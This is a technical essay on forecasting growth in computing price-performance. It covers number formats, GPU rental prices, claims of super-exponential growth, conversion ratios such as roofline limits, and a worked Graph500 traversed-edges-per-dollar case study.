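- In each chip's fastest format, which is 8-bit for the H100 and 4-bit for the GB300, it rose 5.8-fold, or tenfold every 3 years.
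- In bit-operations, it rose 2.9-fold, or tenfold every 4.9 years.

Epoch's 2026 estimate measures performance in bit-operations, which are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. Two 4-bit operations therefore count as much as one 8-bit operation. This unit would remove the effect of changing formats if halving the number of bits exactly doubled the speed. But the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so some of the gain from the shorter format remains in the estimate.

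Comparisons in marketing material often include the full gain from switching to a shorter number format. NVIDIA describes the GB300 generation's 4-bit speed as a 7.5-fold increase over Hopper. Hopper chips have no 4-bit mode, so the comparison is with their 8-bit speed. Measured in bit-operations, the increase is half as large.

A 4-bit operation is often nearly as useful as an 8-bit one for running a trained model, but training is more sensitive to rounding errors. NVIDIA says that running a model in its 4-bit format often reduces accuracy by less than about 1% compared with 8-bit numbers. The format can also change which chip offers the most arithmetic per dollar. In 2023, Epoch AI found that a consumer card from AMD, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, offered the most at 32 bits. At 4 bits, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much per dollar as the AMD card.

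Even where short numbers work well, developers can't keep gaining for long by switching to shorter ones. Getting from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for more. Extrapolating the three-year rate assumes that developers will soon compute with 2-bit and then 1-bit numbers, after which no further halving is possible.

### Why rents rose while chips improved

All these rates are based on purchase prices, except that Epoch's 2023 estimate uses other prices for some chips. Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, and rents depend on how many chips are available as well as on manufacturing costs. If rent increases proportionally more than speed from one chip to a better one, a customer gets less computing per dollar from the better chip.

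The price of renting an H100 chip from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rose between 2025 and 2026. AWS rents out blocks of reserved AI chips at rates that it adjusts to supply and demand. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a server with eight H100s in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025, or $3.93 per chip. By the summer of 2026, the rate was $5.19 per chip. IntuitionLabs found a rate of $5.97 in October 2026, 52% more than in March 2025. Since the chip was the same, its performance per rental dollar fell by a third.

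AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced price cuts of up to 45% in June 2025 for H100 servers rented without a reservation. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that in January 2026 AWS raised the reserved rate for servers with the H200, a later Hopper chip, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. By the summer, that rate had reached $47.76.

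Newer chips did not make up for this in every number format. The table below shows the peak speed of four NVIDIA chips divided by the rates that AWS charged in its main US regions before the October 2026 update. The B200 and B300 are the smaller-server versions of the two Blackwell chips.

| Chip | Rent per hour | 16-bit speed per dollar an hour (trillion operations per second) | Speed in fastest format per dollar an hour |
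|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $1.48 | 212 | 423 (8-bit) |
| H100 (2022) | $5.19 | 191 | 381 (8-bit) |
| B200 (2024) | $12.36 | 182 | 728 (4-bit) |
| B300 (2025) | $14.04 | 160 | 962 (4-bit) |

For 16-bit work, each new generation gave slightly less peak arithmetic per dollar than the one before. The B300 offered clearly more per dollar only to customers who could use 4-bit numbers. Customers who rent newer chips may also be paying for features that peak arithmetic doesn't measure, such as larger and faster memory. These are one company's prices, and many customers negotiate lower ones.

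Contract prices also turned upward. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and customers, found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI agents and for image and video generation absorbed the spare capacity, although many people in the industry had expected Hopper rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Memory prices also rose sharply, and server makers raised their own prices by even more, which led some operators to delay or abandon new installations. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange deals in it, but the AWS price list independently confirms the direction.

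Because rents change this much, the growth rate depends heavily on the final date. In the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Using the midpoints, the H100's performance per rental dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every ten years. Six months later the range was $2.10 to $2.70, and the same calculation gives a rate of tenfold in nearly 30 years.

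Different kinds of rental price can also diverge. The composite index, which combines posted prices from many providers with the contract survey, stayed close to $2.80 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose by 38%. Providers change their posted on-demand prices only occasionally, and by February on-demand H100s had sold out, so their posted prices were a poor guide to the cost of computing.

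A forecast of hourly cost therefore needs to specify whether it is for the machine's owner or for a customer renting it. AI Impacts spreads the purchase price over a machine's working life, which gives the owner's cost, and this changes slowly. A customer pays that cost plus whatever margin the market allows. The owner's cost and the customer's price should change at similar rates over decades, because the margin can't rise or fall forever. Over two or three years, though, a change in the margin can affect the customer's price more than all the progress in the chips.

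### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Some writers think that all the rates since 2010 are too low to use for forecasting. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* argued from older data that growth itself speeds up over time. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), applied the idea to current chips. It extends a graph by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that runs from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to modern processors, and fits a curve with an exponent inside the exponent. A curve of that kind has the form

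log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b*e^(*kt*)

where *C* is performance per dollar, *t* is time and the other letters are constants. Growth in powers of ten per year is *bk*e^(*kt*), which itself rises exponentially. The time per tenfold therefore shrinks by the same percentage every year. For 2023, the post's curve gave a doubling time of 0.93 years, or tenfold every 3.1 years. By 2030, performance per dollar would be roughly 1,000 times higher, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential trend.

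The argument for preferring this curve is that each technology follows an S-shape, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. A study of GPUs since 2006 covers only one such technology, and may cover the period when its growth is flattening. When another technology replaces it, growth returns to the long-run curve. This is a good reason not to project a short trend far ahead, and it means that a few slow years can't refute the theory.

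The longer record gives it little support, though. Nordhaus's 2007 estimates count against the post's claim that anyone using an exponential trend over the past century would have been consistently wrong, by a growing margin. By those estimates, growth slowed from tenfold every 5.1 years in the decade after 1945 to tenfold every 10.7 years between 1975 and 1985. A forecaster who extended the early rate to the later decade would have expected a 91-fold gain, but the actual gain was about 9-fold. The upward bend in Kurzweil's graph comes largely from the very slow progress before the Second World War. A single lasting rise in the growth rate in the 1940s would produce a similar bend without implying any further acceleration.

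More recent data point towards slower growth. A former chip designer replied to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* with figures from Wikipedia's table of computing costs. The first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one ending in 2023 took eleven. These gains average 3, 4.5 and 5.5 years per tenfold. The table's early entries are weak, but the theory of super-exponential growth predicts that these intervals should shorten.

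The post's comparison of recent chips mixes number formats. It lists the AMD RX 7600, a $270 graphics card, at 21.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the text gives nearly the same figure for 32-bit operations. The post's H100 figures assume a shortcut that skips half the numbers in a calculation, which doubles the nominal speed. Such figures are not directly comparable, as another reader objected.

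Other readers raised physical limits. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author answered that the forecast concerns price, which can fall without any improvement in the chip. A company with high profit margins, such as NVIDIA, could lower its prices this way. But cutting a margin lowers the price only once, and AMD, which made the card used as the post's latest data point, had little margin to cut. In 2023, it earned $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue.

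At the rate the curve forecast for 2023, without any acceleration, performance per dollar would have risen 7.8-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 data show a 2.5-fold rise in the sales-weighted average for chips. The comparison is imperfect because the curve follows the best-value hardware, not the average purchase. From the H100 to the GB300, performance per dollar in each chip's fastest format did grow at the predicted rate of tenfold every three years, but only if a 4-bit operation counts as equal to an 8-bit one. For the sales-weighted average to reach a thousandfold gain by mid-2030, it would have to rise a further 400-fold in four and a half years, or tenfold every 1.7 years.

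## Checking whether a growth rate can be transferred

Suppose a forecaster has a sound growth rate for FLOPS per dollar over a chosen period, for a chosen number format and kind of price. To apply that rate to another measure, the forecaster also needs the conversion ratio, which is the amount of the new measure that a machine delivers per unit of arithmetic, such as GTEPS per teraflop.

### Splitting the growth rate in two

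For any performance measure X,

X per dollar = FLOPS per dollar × X per FLOPS

This holds for every machine by definition, because the FLOPS cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

growth of X per dollar = growth of FLOPS per dollar + growth of X per FLOPS

Each rate is in powers of ten per year, which is one divided by the number of years a tenfold increase takes. The rate for FLOPS applies unchanged to another measure only if the last term is zero, meaning that the conversion ratio does not change over time.

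For example, tenfold growth every four years is 0.25 powers of ten a year. If the conversion ratio falls by 10% a year, it loses 0.046 powers of ten a year, since log₁₀ 0.9 = −0.046. X per dollar then grows by 0.204 powers of ten a year, or tenfold every 4.9 years. After ten years, the ratio is 35% of its starting value (0.9¹⁰), and X per dollar has grown 110-fold instead of the projected 316-fold. The same 10% annual fall delays a target by more when arithmetic per dollar grows more slowly. If arithmetic per dollar grew tenfold every eight years, a hundredfold gain in X per dollar would take 25 years instead of 16.

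Real drifts can be much larger. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to the top NVIDIA data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Across 18 chips, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 68.7% a year, memory bandwidth by 29.6% and the release price by 22.7%. Ordinary annual rates have to be multiplied or divided, not added:

- Arithmetic per dollar grew by a factor of 1.687 / 1.227 = 1.375 a year.
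- Bandwidth per unit of arithmetic changed by a factor of 1.296 / 1.687 = 0.768 a year.
- Bandwidth per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 1.375 × 0.768 = 1.056 a year.

That is 5.6% a year, the same figure that Del Sozzo and colleagues got by fitting bandwidth per dollar directly. The two figures must agree when all the trends come from the same chips, so the match only confirms the calculation. But the example shows how much the conversion ratio can matter. Suppose a forecaster in 2007 had known exactly how fast arithmetic per dollar would grow over the next 18 years. Applying that rate to bandwidth per dollar would have predicted a gain of about 300-fold, while the actual gain was less than threefold.

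The ratio and the price trend also have to use the same number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, for which the sample has only 12 chips, operations per unit of bandwidth grew by 7.3% a year. Combining that ratio with the 16-bit price trend would give a growth rate of 28% a year for bandwidth per dollar, five times the true rate.

### Why agreement between machines is weak evidence

AI Impacts justified applying the FLOPS growth rate to TEPS by noting that the top eight machines on the Graph500 list all delivered roughly 1 to 2 GTEPS per teraflop. But a ratio can be similar across machines at one time and still change over time. If each year's new machines delivered 10% fewer TEPS per FLOPS than the last year's, all the machines from any one year could still have the same ratio. The ratio can also differ twentyfold between two designs, as it does between Fugaku and Frontier, while the average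 for new machines stays the same from year to year.

The eight machines were also too close in age to reveal a drift in the ratio. The five that AI Impacts priced date from 2011 to 2013. A fall of 10% a year would have lowered the ratio by 19% over those two years, while the ratios of the eight machines had a standard deviation of about 22% of their mean. If eight machines with this much scatter were spread evenly over two years and showed no drift, the 95% confidence interval for the annual change would still run from a fall of 25% to a rise of 34%. Spreading them over ten years would shrink the interval to about 6% a year in either direction. To measure drift, a forecaster needs older and newer machines more than additional machines of the same age.

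Economists have long known of this problem. In *The Validity of Cross-Sectionally Estimated Behavior Equations in Time Series Applications*, Kuh (1959) studied how companies' investment depends on their internal funds and capital stock. Estimates from comparing different companies often differed from those from following companies over time, so Kuh recommended collecting both kinds of data for the same companies.

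Ecologists make a similar substitution when they predict how a forest will respond to a changing climate by comparing forests in different climates. *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate* found that this method overestimates how strongly the mass of living trees responds in the short term. Forests in different places have had a long time to adjust to their climates, while a forest's changes over a few years depend on slow growth and past disturbances.

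These cases don't show whether a computing ratio will rise or fall, but the reason for caution is the same. Machines built in the same year share much of their manufacturing technology and differ mainly in design, but over ten years the technology changes too.

A comparison of machines from one year is still useful for converting a level of performance. Grace argued that treating MIPS and millions of FLOPS as roughly equivalent was precise enough for estimating the brain's computing power, because a tenfold difference corresponds to only about four years of progress. That is right for a level, because an error in it causes the same delay for every target, whereas an error in the growth rate causes a longer delay for more distant targets. With the 10% annual drift in the example above, a hundredfold gain arrives 1.8 years late and a ten-thousandfold gain 3.6 years late.

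### When the ratio depends on the machine's power

Sometimes the conversion ratio changes in a regular way as machines get faster. A power law describes this:

X = *c* × FLOPS^*b*

where *c* and *b* are constants. The conversion ratio is then *c* × FLOPS^(*b* − 1). It stays constant if *b* is 1 and falls as machines get faster if *b* is less than 1. In logarithms, X grows *b* times as fast as FLOPS, so the forecaster divides the years per tenfold by *b*.

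MIPS and FLOPS provide a test, because both have a long price record. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a power law to computers with known speeds in both units. Grace, who corrected an apparent slip in the units, gives it as

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

where MFLOPS are millions of FLOPS. A computer with ten times the MIPS of another would thus have about 7.8 times the FLOPS. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, so the exponent predicts 5.6 / 0.89 = 6.3 years for FLOPS per dollar. The measured figure was 7.7 years, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.2.

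The correction closes only a third of the gap. Allowing for the uncertainty in the MIPS trend widens the prediction to a range of 6.0 to 6.6 years, which barely overlaps the measured interval. Over 60 years, the central prediction would overestimate the gain in FLOPS per dollar by a factor of about 55.

The calculation assumes that an exponent fitted to whole machines also holds per dollar. If *P* is the price of a machine, dividing the power law by *P* gives

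FLOPS / *P* = *c* × (MIPS / *P*)^*b* × *P*^(*b* − 1)

The last factor doesn't affect the growth rate only if the typical price stays the same. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, a machine's MIPS grew tenfold every 7.1 years, more slowly than MIPS per dollar, which implies that prices fell by about 8% a year after adjusting for inflation. Including this fall shortens the predicted tenfold time for FLOPS per dollar from 6.3 to 6.1 years, further from the measured 7.7, so falling prices can't explain the mismatch. It may come from differences between the machines in the two price series, or the exponent may be wrong for changes over time.

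Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the exponent separately to five-year periods between 1970 and 2000, the more reliable values were all close to 1. The exponent could be near 1 within each period but 0.89 overall if newer machines delivered fewer FLOPS per MIPS than older ones of the same power. The overall exponent would then mix differences between machines with changes over time, and would understate the drift. An exponent of about 0.73 would match the measured trend for FLOPS per dollar.

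The exponent was also slightly above 1 for cheap computers and lower for expensive ones, although the sample of computers with all three figures was small. Sandberg and Bostrom thought 0.8 was probably a safe assumption for the future, but said the exponent could exceed 1 if chip designers concentrated on numerical work, as in graphics cards. With an exponent of 0.8, the prediction for FLOPS per dollar becomes 7.0 years, which is within the measured interval.

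They used this value in a formula for the computing power that a fixed budget would buy in future. Fixing the budget avoids the problem of changing prices. But the formula implies that doubling the budget buys only 1.74 times the FLOPS, although a buyer could get twice the FLOPS by buying two of the same machine. An exponent fitted to single machines is therefore a poor guide to work that many machines can share.

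For ordinary computers, the roadmap used an exponent of 0.88 to project FLOPS per dollar, which gives tenfold growth every 6.4 years. Sandberg and Bostrom had directly measured tenfold growth every 7.7 years. Over 30 years, the converted rate gives a gain almost seven times as large as the measured rate does. The direct measurement was noisier, but it needed no assumption about the exponent.

### How the limiting part can change

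Even a ratio that has been stable for years can start to drift. The roofline model, from Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, explains why. It treats a program's speed as subject to two limits, the processor's peak arithmetic speed and the rate at which memory can supply data:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program's operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. On a graph of attainable speed against operations per byte, the limit rises and then becomes flat. The bend, called the ridge point, is where operations per byte equals peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a program below the ridge point, and faster memory doesn't help one above it.

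Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed, but AMD kept the same socket and memory channels. A system with two X2 chips could do 17.6 billion operations per second and read about 15 billion bytes per second. For the X4 system, the figures were 74 billion and 16.6 billion. The formula gives the following limits.

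| Operations per byte | X2 limit (billion operations per second) | X4 limit (billion operations per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.1-fold |
| 2 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 1.9-fold |
| 8 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.2-fold |

Only a program in the last row gets the full benefit of the faster arithmetic. The four scientific programs that Williams and colleagues tested fell far short of that row, doing between 0.25 and 1.64 operations per byte once tuned. One multiplied a sparse matrix, a table of mostly zeros, by a list of numbers. An Intel Xeon system with a peak of 75 billion operations per second ran it at only 2.8 billion, while an IBM Cell system with a peak of 29 billion ran it at 11.8 billion. The program had been tuned for each machine, so poor programming does not explain why the Xeon was slower.

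The same reasoning applies to other parts of a machine and other kinds of work. Dividing a part's capacity by the amount that one unit of work needs gives the highest speed that part allows, and the part with the lowest result limits the whole machine. In a large graph search, for example, that part may be the network. A measure of performance therefore tends to grow at the rate of whichever part limits it.

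Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth improve at different rates. In *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*, McCalpin (2021) estimated that peak arithmetic per processor grew 50% to 60% a year and memory bandwidth about 23%. Designers can increase arithmetic speed by adding cores and making each core do more per clock cycle. To raise bandwidth, they need faster connections to the memory or more of them, and more connections require extra pins, which cost money.

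Suppose that arithmetic grows by 55% a year and bandwidth by 23%, and that a program does four times as many operations per byte as it needs to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. The ridge point rises by 26% a year, so it reaches the program's ratio of operations to bytes after six years. Until then, the program speeds up by 55% a year and its conversion ratio stays constant. Afterwards, it speeds up by 23% a year. Over ten years it becomes about 32 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have predicted 80 times, and checking that forecast against the first six years would have revealed no problem.

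Based on data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ridge point of NVIDIA's top chips rose from 4.5 operations per byte in 2007 (for 32-bit arithmetic) to about 290 in 2025 (for 16-bit). A program that did 50 operations per byte could have used all of the 2007 chip's arithmetic capacity. Switching to 16-bit numbers would halve the program's data and so double its operations per byte to 100, but it would still leave about two thirds of the 2025 chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

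The limit on performance can also change within a single application. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two stages in running a language model. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage often limited by arithmetic. It then produces its answer one token (a piece of text) at a time, and this stage is limited by memory. Operators can shift this limit with software by handling several users' requests together, so that the chip does more arithmetic on each number it reads from memory.

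A forecaster can find the limiting part by changing one specification at a time and recalculating the speed. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a simulator for AI hardware, does this for a model with 8 billion parameters answering one request at a time. Raising memory bandwidth by 10% cut the time per token by 8.8%, while raising peak arithmetic speed by 10% made no difference. The simulator uses the roofline formula, so these results don't independently test it. Timing real programs on chips with different ratios of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth would give stronger evidence.

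### How the uncertainties combine

A transferred forecast depends on two estimated rates, and the errors in both affect the result. If *s*_F is the standard error of the growth rate for FLOPS per dollar, *s*_R that of the drift in the conversion ratio, and *ρ* the correlation between the two errors, the combined standard error is

*s*_X = √(*s*_F² + *s*_R² + 2*ρ* *s*_F *s*_R)

All the rates have to be in logarithms. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the last term disappears. The same formula then works for the half-widths of confidence intervals, if both intervals have the same confidence level and the errors are roughly normal.

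For example, Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, which is 0.173 ± 0.043 in powers of ten per year, with a 90% interval. If the conversion ratio fell by 10% a year, with a 90% interval from an 18% fall to a 1% fall, its drift would be −0.046 ± 0.040 in the same units. Adding the two gives 0.127 ± 0.059, so X per dollar would grow about 19-fold in ten years, with a 90% interval of 5-fold to 73-fold. Treating the ratio's drift as known exactly would give an interval of 7-fold to 51-fold, which is misleadingly narrow.

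The result is 7.8 years per tenfold, with an interval of 5.4 to 14.6. The interval is lopsided because years per tenfold (*T*) is the reciprocal of the growth rate, so a small error in the rate produces an error about *T*² times as large in *T*. An error of 0.01 powers of ten a year therefore changes a four-year figure by about 0.16 years but a twelve-year figure by about 1.4 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues use an equivalent formula for doubling times. Forecasters should combine logarithmic rates before converting to years.

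The errors in FLOPS per dollar and X per FLOPS are often related. If a specification sheet overstates a new chip's arithmetic speed, the estimate of FLOPS per dollar is too high and the estimate of X per FLOPS is too low by the same factor. The errors cancel when both figures come from the same chip, but not when the price trend and the conversion ratio come from different samples. A forecaster who has prices, FLOPS and X for the same machines over a long enough period can skip the conversion and fit X per dollar directly. The transfer is most useful when price data are scarce, because the conversion ratio can be measured without them.

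These intervals measure how precisely the data determine the past rates. None of them allows for a change in the limiting part, so a forecaster has to judge separately whether those rates will continue.

### A checklist for transferring a rate

A forecaster should make the checks below in order, because there is little point in studying how a ratio changes over time if it combines figures from different machines or prices.

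1. Check that all the figures come from the same machines. Del Sozzo and colleagues had bandwidth figures for 102 NVIDIA chips but prices for only 68. Dividing the bandwidth trend for all 102 by the price trend for the 68 gives growth in bandwidth per dollar of 6.8% a year. Fitting only the chips with prices gives 7.8%.

2. Use the same price basis throughout. The price has to cover every part that the new measure depends on. A trend based on chip prices leaves out the network, which a large graph search needs, and a trend in purchase prices may not match rents.

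3. Find the part that limits the new measure, and estimate whether it will still be the limit at the end of the forecast. If another part will take over, use a separate growth rate for the years after the change.

4. Check that the software is mature. Sequoia and Mira, two of the machines in the AI Impacts comparison, had lower Graph500 scores when first tested than they did later. A trend that includes such gains will overstate the progress of the hardware, and the gains may soon run out.

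5. Check that the sample represents the machines the forecast is about. AI Impacts took its eight from the top of the Graph500 list, which favours machines with unusually high TEPS for their FLOPS. Three of the five with prices also shared one IBM design, Blue Gene/Q, so their agreement counts for less than that of three separate designs.

6. Measure the conversion ratio over several generations of hardware. NVIDIA's move to stacked memory in 2016 more than doubled the bandwidth of its best data-centre chips. A year later, its tensor cores greatly increased their 16-bit arithmetic speed. A record that included only one of these changes could give the wrong size for the drift, or even the wrong direction.

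## A worked case: traversed edges per second per dollar

The 2015 AI Impacts projection for traversed edges per second (TEPS) per dollar assumed that FLOPS per dollar grow tenfold every four years and that TEPS per FLOPS stays constant. Ten more years of Graph500 results make it possible to test each assumption separately.

### What the search measures

Graph500 uses an artificial graph called a Kronecker graph. According to RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, a few of its vertices have very many connections and most have only a few, much as in a social network. The operator chooses the graph's scale. A graph of scale 40 has 2⁴⁰ vertices and 16 times as many edges. Before searching, the machine converts the shuffled list of edges into the data structure its search program uses. The benchmark times this step but leaves it out of the TEPS score. Each of the 64 searches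 then records, for every vertex, the neighbour from which it was first reached, and only the time for this step counts towards the score. Afterwards, the machine checks each result. In *854.graph500 s*, the version distributed by the benchmarking consortium SPEC, these checks include confirming that the search visited no vertex twice and that connected vertices are at most one level apart.

The score counts every edge in the part of the graph that the search reached, including edges the program never checked. A good program skips most of them. Late in a search, for example, it can check each unreached vertex for a neighbour it has already reached, and ignore the vertex's other edges once it finds one. A vertex has 32 connections on average, since each edge has two ends, so the saving can be large. A TEPS score therefore measures how fast a machine and its program finish a standard task, which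 isn't quite the same as how fast they follow edges.

### The 2015 calculation

AI Impacts took the eight highest-scoring machines on the Graph500 list and found prices for five, mostly from second-hand sources. It spread each price over five years and added the cost of electricity, as in the earlier Sequoia example.

| Machine | GTEPS | Price (millions) | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Scaled by cores used |
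|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia (United States) | 23,751 | $250 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| K computer (Japan) | 19,585 | $1,000 | $1.20 | $1.13 |
| Mira (United States) | 14,982 | $50 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Tianhe-2 (China) | 2,061 | $390 | $4.75 | $0.30 |
| Blue Joule (United Kingdom) | 1,427 | $55.3 | $0.91 | $0.46 |

The last column corrects for machines that ran the search on only some of their processor cores. AI Impacts reasoned that a buyer who only wanted TEPS wouldn't pay for the idle cores, so it reduced the price in proportion. It acknowledged that costs don't really scale this way.

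The correction matters most for Tianhe-2, which apparently used 6% of its cores. Graph500 lists the run at 8,192 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), with 24 cores each. That is about half of the machine's 16,000 nodes, using only their ordinary processors. Most of Tianhe-2's cores were in coprocessors, which the search didn't use. Scaling by cores brings the price close to Sequoia's, which AI Impacts took as support for the Sequoia figure. Scaling by nodes gives $2.43 per GTEPS-hour, nine times Sequoia's price. The right price is somewhere between the two, because a version of Tianhe-2 without coprocessors would have been cheaper, but not 94% cheaper.

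AI Impacts based its estimate on Sequoia because Sequoia's price came from the laboratory that bought it. Mira appears to cost a third as much per GTEPS-hour, but its $50 million price was a forecast from an unknown source. Argonne National Laboratory bought Mira with part of a $180 million grant. If it had spent the whole grant on Mira, the cost would have been $0.29 per GTEPS-hour.

As a check, AI Impacts looked at an iPad 3 near the bottom of the list. It cost $349.99 and scored 0.0304 GTEPS, which over five years also comes to $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, excluding electricity. AI Impacts concluded that the price per GTEPS-hour probably doesn't vary much between small and large machines.

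The match looks like a coincidence. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, includes a Nexus 7 tablet from 2013 that scored 0.535 GTEPS, almost 18 times as much as the iPad. Even at the iPad's price, it would have cost about $650 per GTEPS. Small devices also have an easier task because they search smaller graphs. The Nexus searched a graph of about a million vertices, while Sequoia's had 2.2 trillion. A single server at Hunan University reached 1,845 GTEPS on a graph of 67 million vertices, nearly as much as Tianhe-2 achieved using half the machine on a graph a thousand times larger. Prices per GTEPS for small machines are therefore a poor guide to the cost of searching a brain-sized graph.

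### From a ratio to a growth rate

The early Graph500 scores were a poor guide to growth. The top score rose by 3.5 orders of magnitude in the list's first two years, or tenfold every seven months, and then stopped rising. A presentation by the list's organisers attributed the rise to the "maturation of the benchmark", and AI Impacts sensibly declined to extrapolate it. The record has since grown far more slowly, from 23,751 GTEPS in November 2014 to 410,000 in November 2025, or tenfold every nine years.

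Instead, AI Impacts relied on the ratio of GTEPS to Linpack teraflops, again scaled by the cores used. The eight machines had similar ratios of 1 to 2, with a median of 1.9 and a mean of 1.7. A figure for a single graphics processor, about a billion TEPS to a trillion FLOPS, was consistent with these ratios. AI Impacts still called the resulting growth rate quite uncertain.

The agreement was weaker than it looked. Scaling by nodes instead of cores gives Tianhe-2 about 0.1 GTEPS per teraflop. The later lists also show five 4,096-node Blue Gene/Q machines, including Blue Joule, with the same score of 1,427 GTEPS and the same set-up time of 1,348 seconds. Five separate tests would be unlikely to match to the second, so the operators probably entered one measurement five times.

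### The ratio on later machines

The next table pairs traversal scores with Linpack scores. The 2025 traversal scores come from Graph500, except the November record, which NVIDIA announced. Most Linpack scores come from MEXT's *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), in which Japan's science ministry summarizes the supercomputer rankings.

| Machine | Nodes used in the search | GTEPS | Linpack (petaflops) | GTEPS per teraflop |
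|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2012 | All | 23,751 | 16.3 | 1.5 |
| K computer, 2011 | Nearly all | 19,585 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Sunway TaihuLight, 2015 | 40,768 | 23,756 | 93 | 0.26 |
| Fugaku, 2020 | 152,064 | 204,068 | 442 | 0.46 |
| Frontier, 2021 | 9,248 | 29,655 | 1,353 | 0.02 |
| Aurora, 2023 | 8,192 | 69,373 | 1,012 | 0.07 |
| Eos (H100 chips), 2023 | 416 | 39,085 | 121 | 0.32 |
| eos-dfw (H100 chips), June 2025 | 512 | 126,815 | 149 (estimate) | 0.85 |
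| eos-dfw, November 2025 | Just over 1,000 | 410,000 | 299 (estimate) | 1.4 |

According to TOP500, NVIDIA's Eos cluster used the same number of cores for Linpack as for Graph500, so its ratio needs no scaling. The table's sources give no Linpack score for the eos-dfw cluster in Dallas, so the two estimates assume that each of its H100s is as fast on Linpack as one in Eos, about 36.5 teraflops. The other ratios use the whole machine's Linpack score. Aurora's search didn't use all of its nodes, but adjusting for this would still leave its ratio below 0.1.

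Of the later machines, only eos-dfw, in its second run, has a ratio within the range AI Impacts found, 1 to 2 GTEPS per teraflop. Sequoia's ratio is 3 to 70 times as high as those of the large national supercomputers. The K computer and Fugaku make the fairest comparison across time, because Fujitsu built both for RIKEN and much the same group tuned the search. By the time Fugaku replaced it, the K computer had reached about 31,000 GTEPS, or 3 per teraflop. Fugaku is 42 times as fast as the K computer on Linpack but less than 7 times as fast at traversing graphs. Over the nine years between them, the ratio fell by about 19% a year.

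LineShine entered the Graph500 list in second place in June 2026, between eos-dfw and Fugaku, according to MEXT's summary. If those two kept their earlier scores, LineShine's is between 204,000 and 410,000 GTEPS. Its Linpack score in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) is 2.198 exaflops, so its ratio would be between 0.09 and 0.19. LineShine is the fastest machine in the world at arithmetic, but this ratio is well below those of the H100 clusters.

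The same summary gives reason to doubt Frontier's very low ratio. Frontier was sixth in June 2025 with 29,655 GTEPS, but the summary places it third that November, ahead of a Wuhan machine that had scored 115,358. Frontier would have needed to nearly quadruple its score, which would raise its ratio to between 0.09 and 0.15. But the summary leaves Frontier out of the top ten in June 2026, so either someone withdrew the entry or one of the columns is wrong. Even the higher ratio is about a tenth of Sequoia's.

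### How much of the gain is software

Eos and eos-dfw use the same model of chip, but their ratios differ fourfold. With eight GPUs per node, Eos scores 12 GTEPS per H100, while eos-dfw scored 31 in June 2025 and 50 five months later. MareNostrum 5, a Spanish supercomputer with four H100s in each of its 1,120 nodes, scores 3.5.

Larger clusters are normally slower per processor, because more of the traffic has to cross the network. Blue Gene/Q machines of 4,096 nodes reached 0.35 GTEPS per node, while Sequoia, with 24 times as many nodes, reached 0.24. In the H100 runs, speed per processor rose even though each run was larger than the one before. Differences in networks and graph size may explain some of the gain, but most of it probably came from software, since the runs all used the same model of chip.

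According to NVIDIA, moving graph data between nodes congests the network, so programmers instead send small "active messages" containing instructions for the processor that holds the data. On earlier systems, ordinary processors handled these messages with a few hundred threads (streams of instructions running side by side). NVIDIA rewrote the software so that GPUs send and process the messages with hundreds of thousands of threads. The GPUs also bundle the messages to use the network more efficiently.

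Fugaku provides a cleaner test, since its hardware stayed the same.

| List | Nodes | Vertices | Set-up time (seconds) | GTEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 158,976 | 2⁴¹ | 670 | 102,956 |
| November 2023 | 152,064 | 2⁴² | 2,389 | 138,867 |
| May 2024 | 152,064 | – | – | 166,029 |
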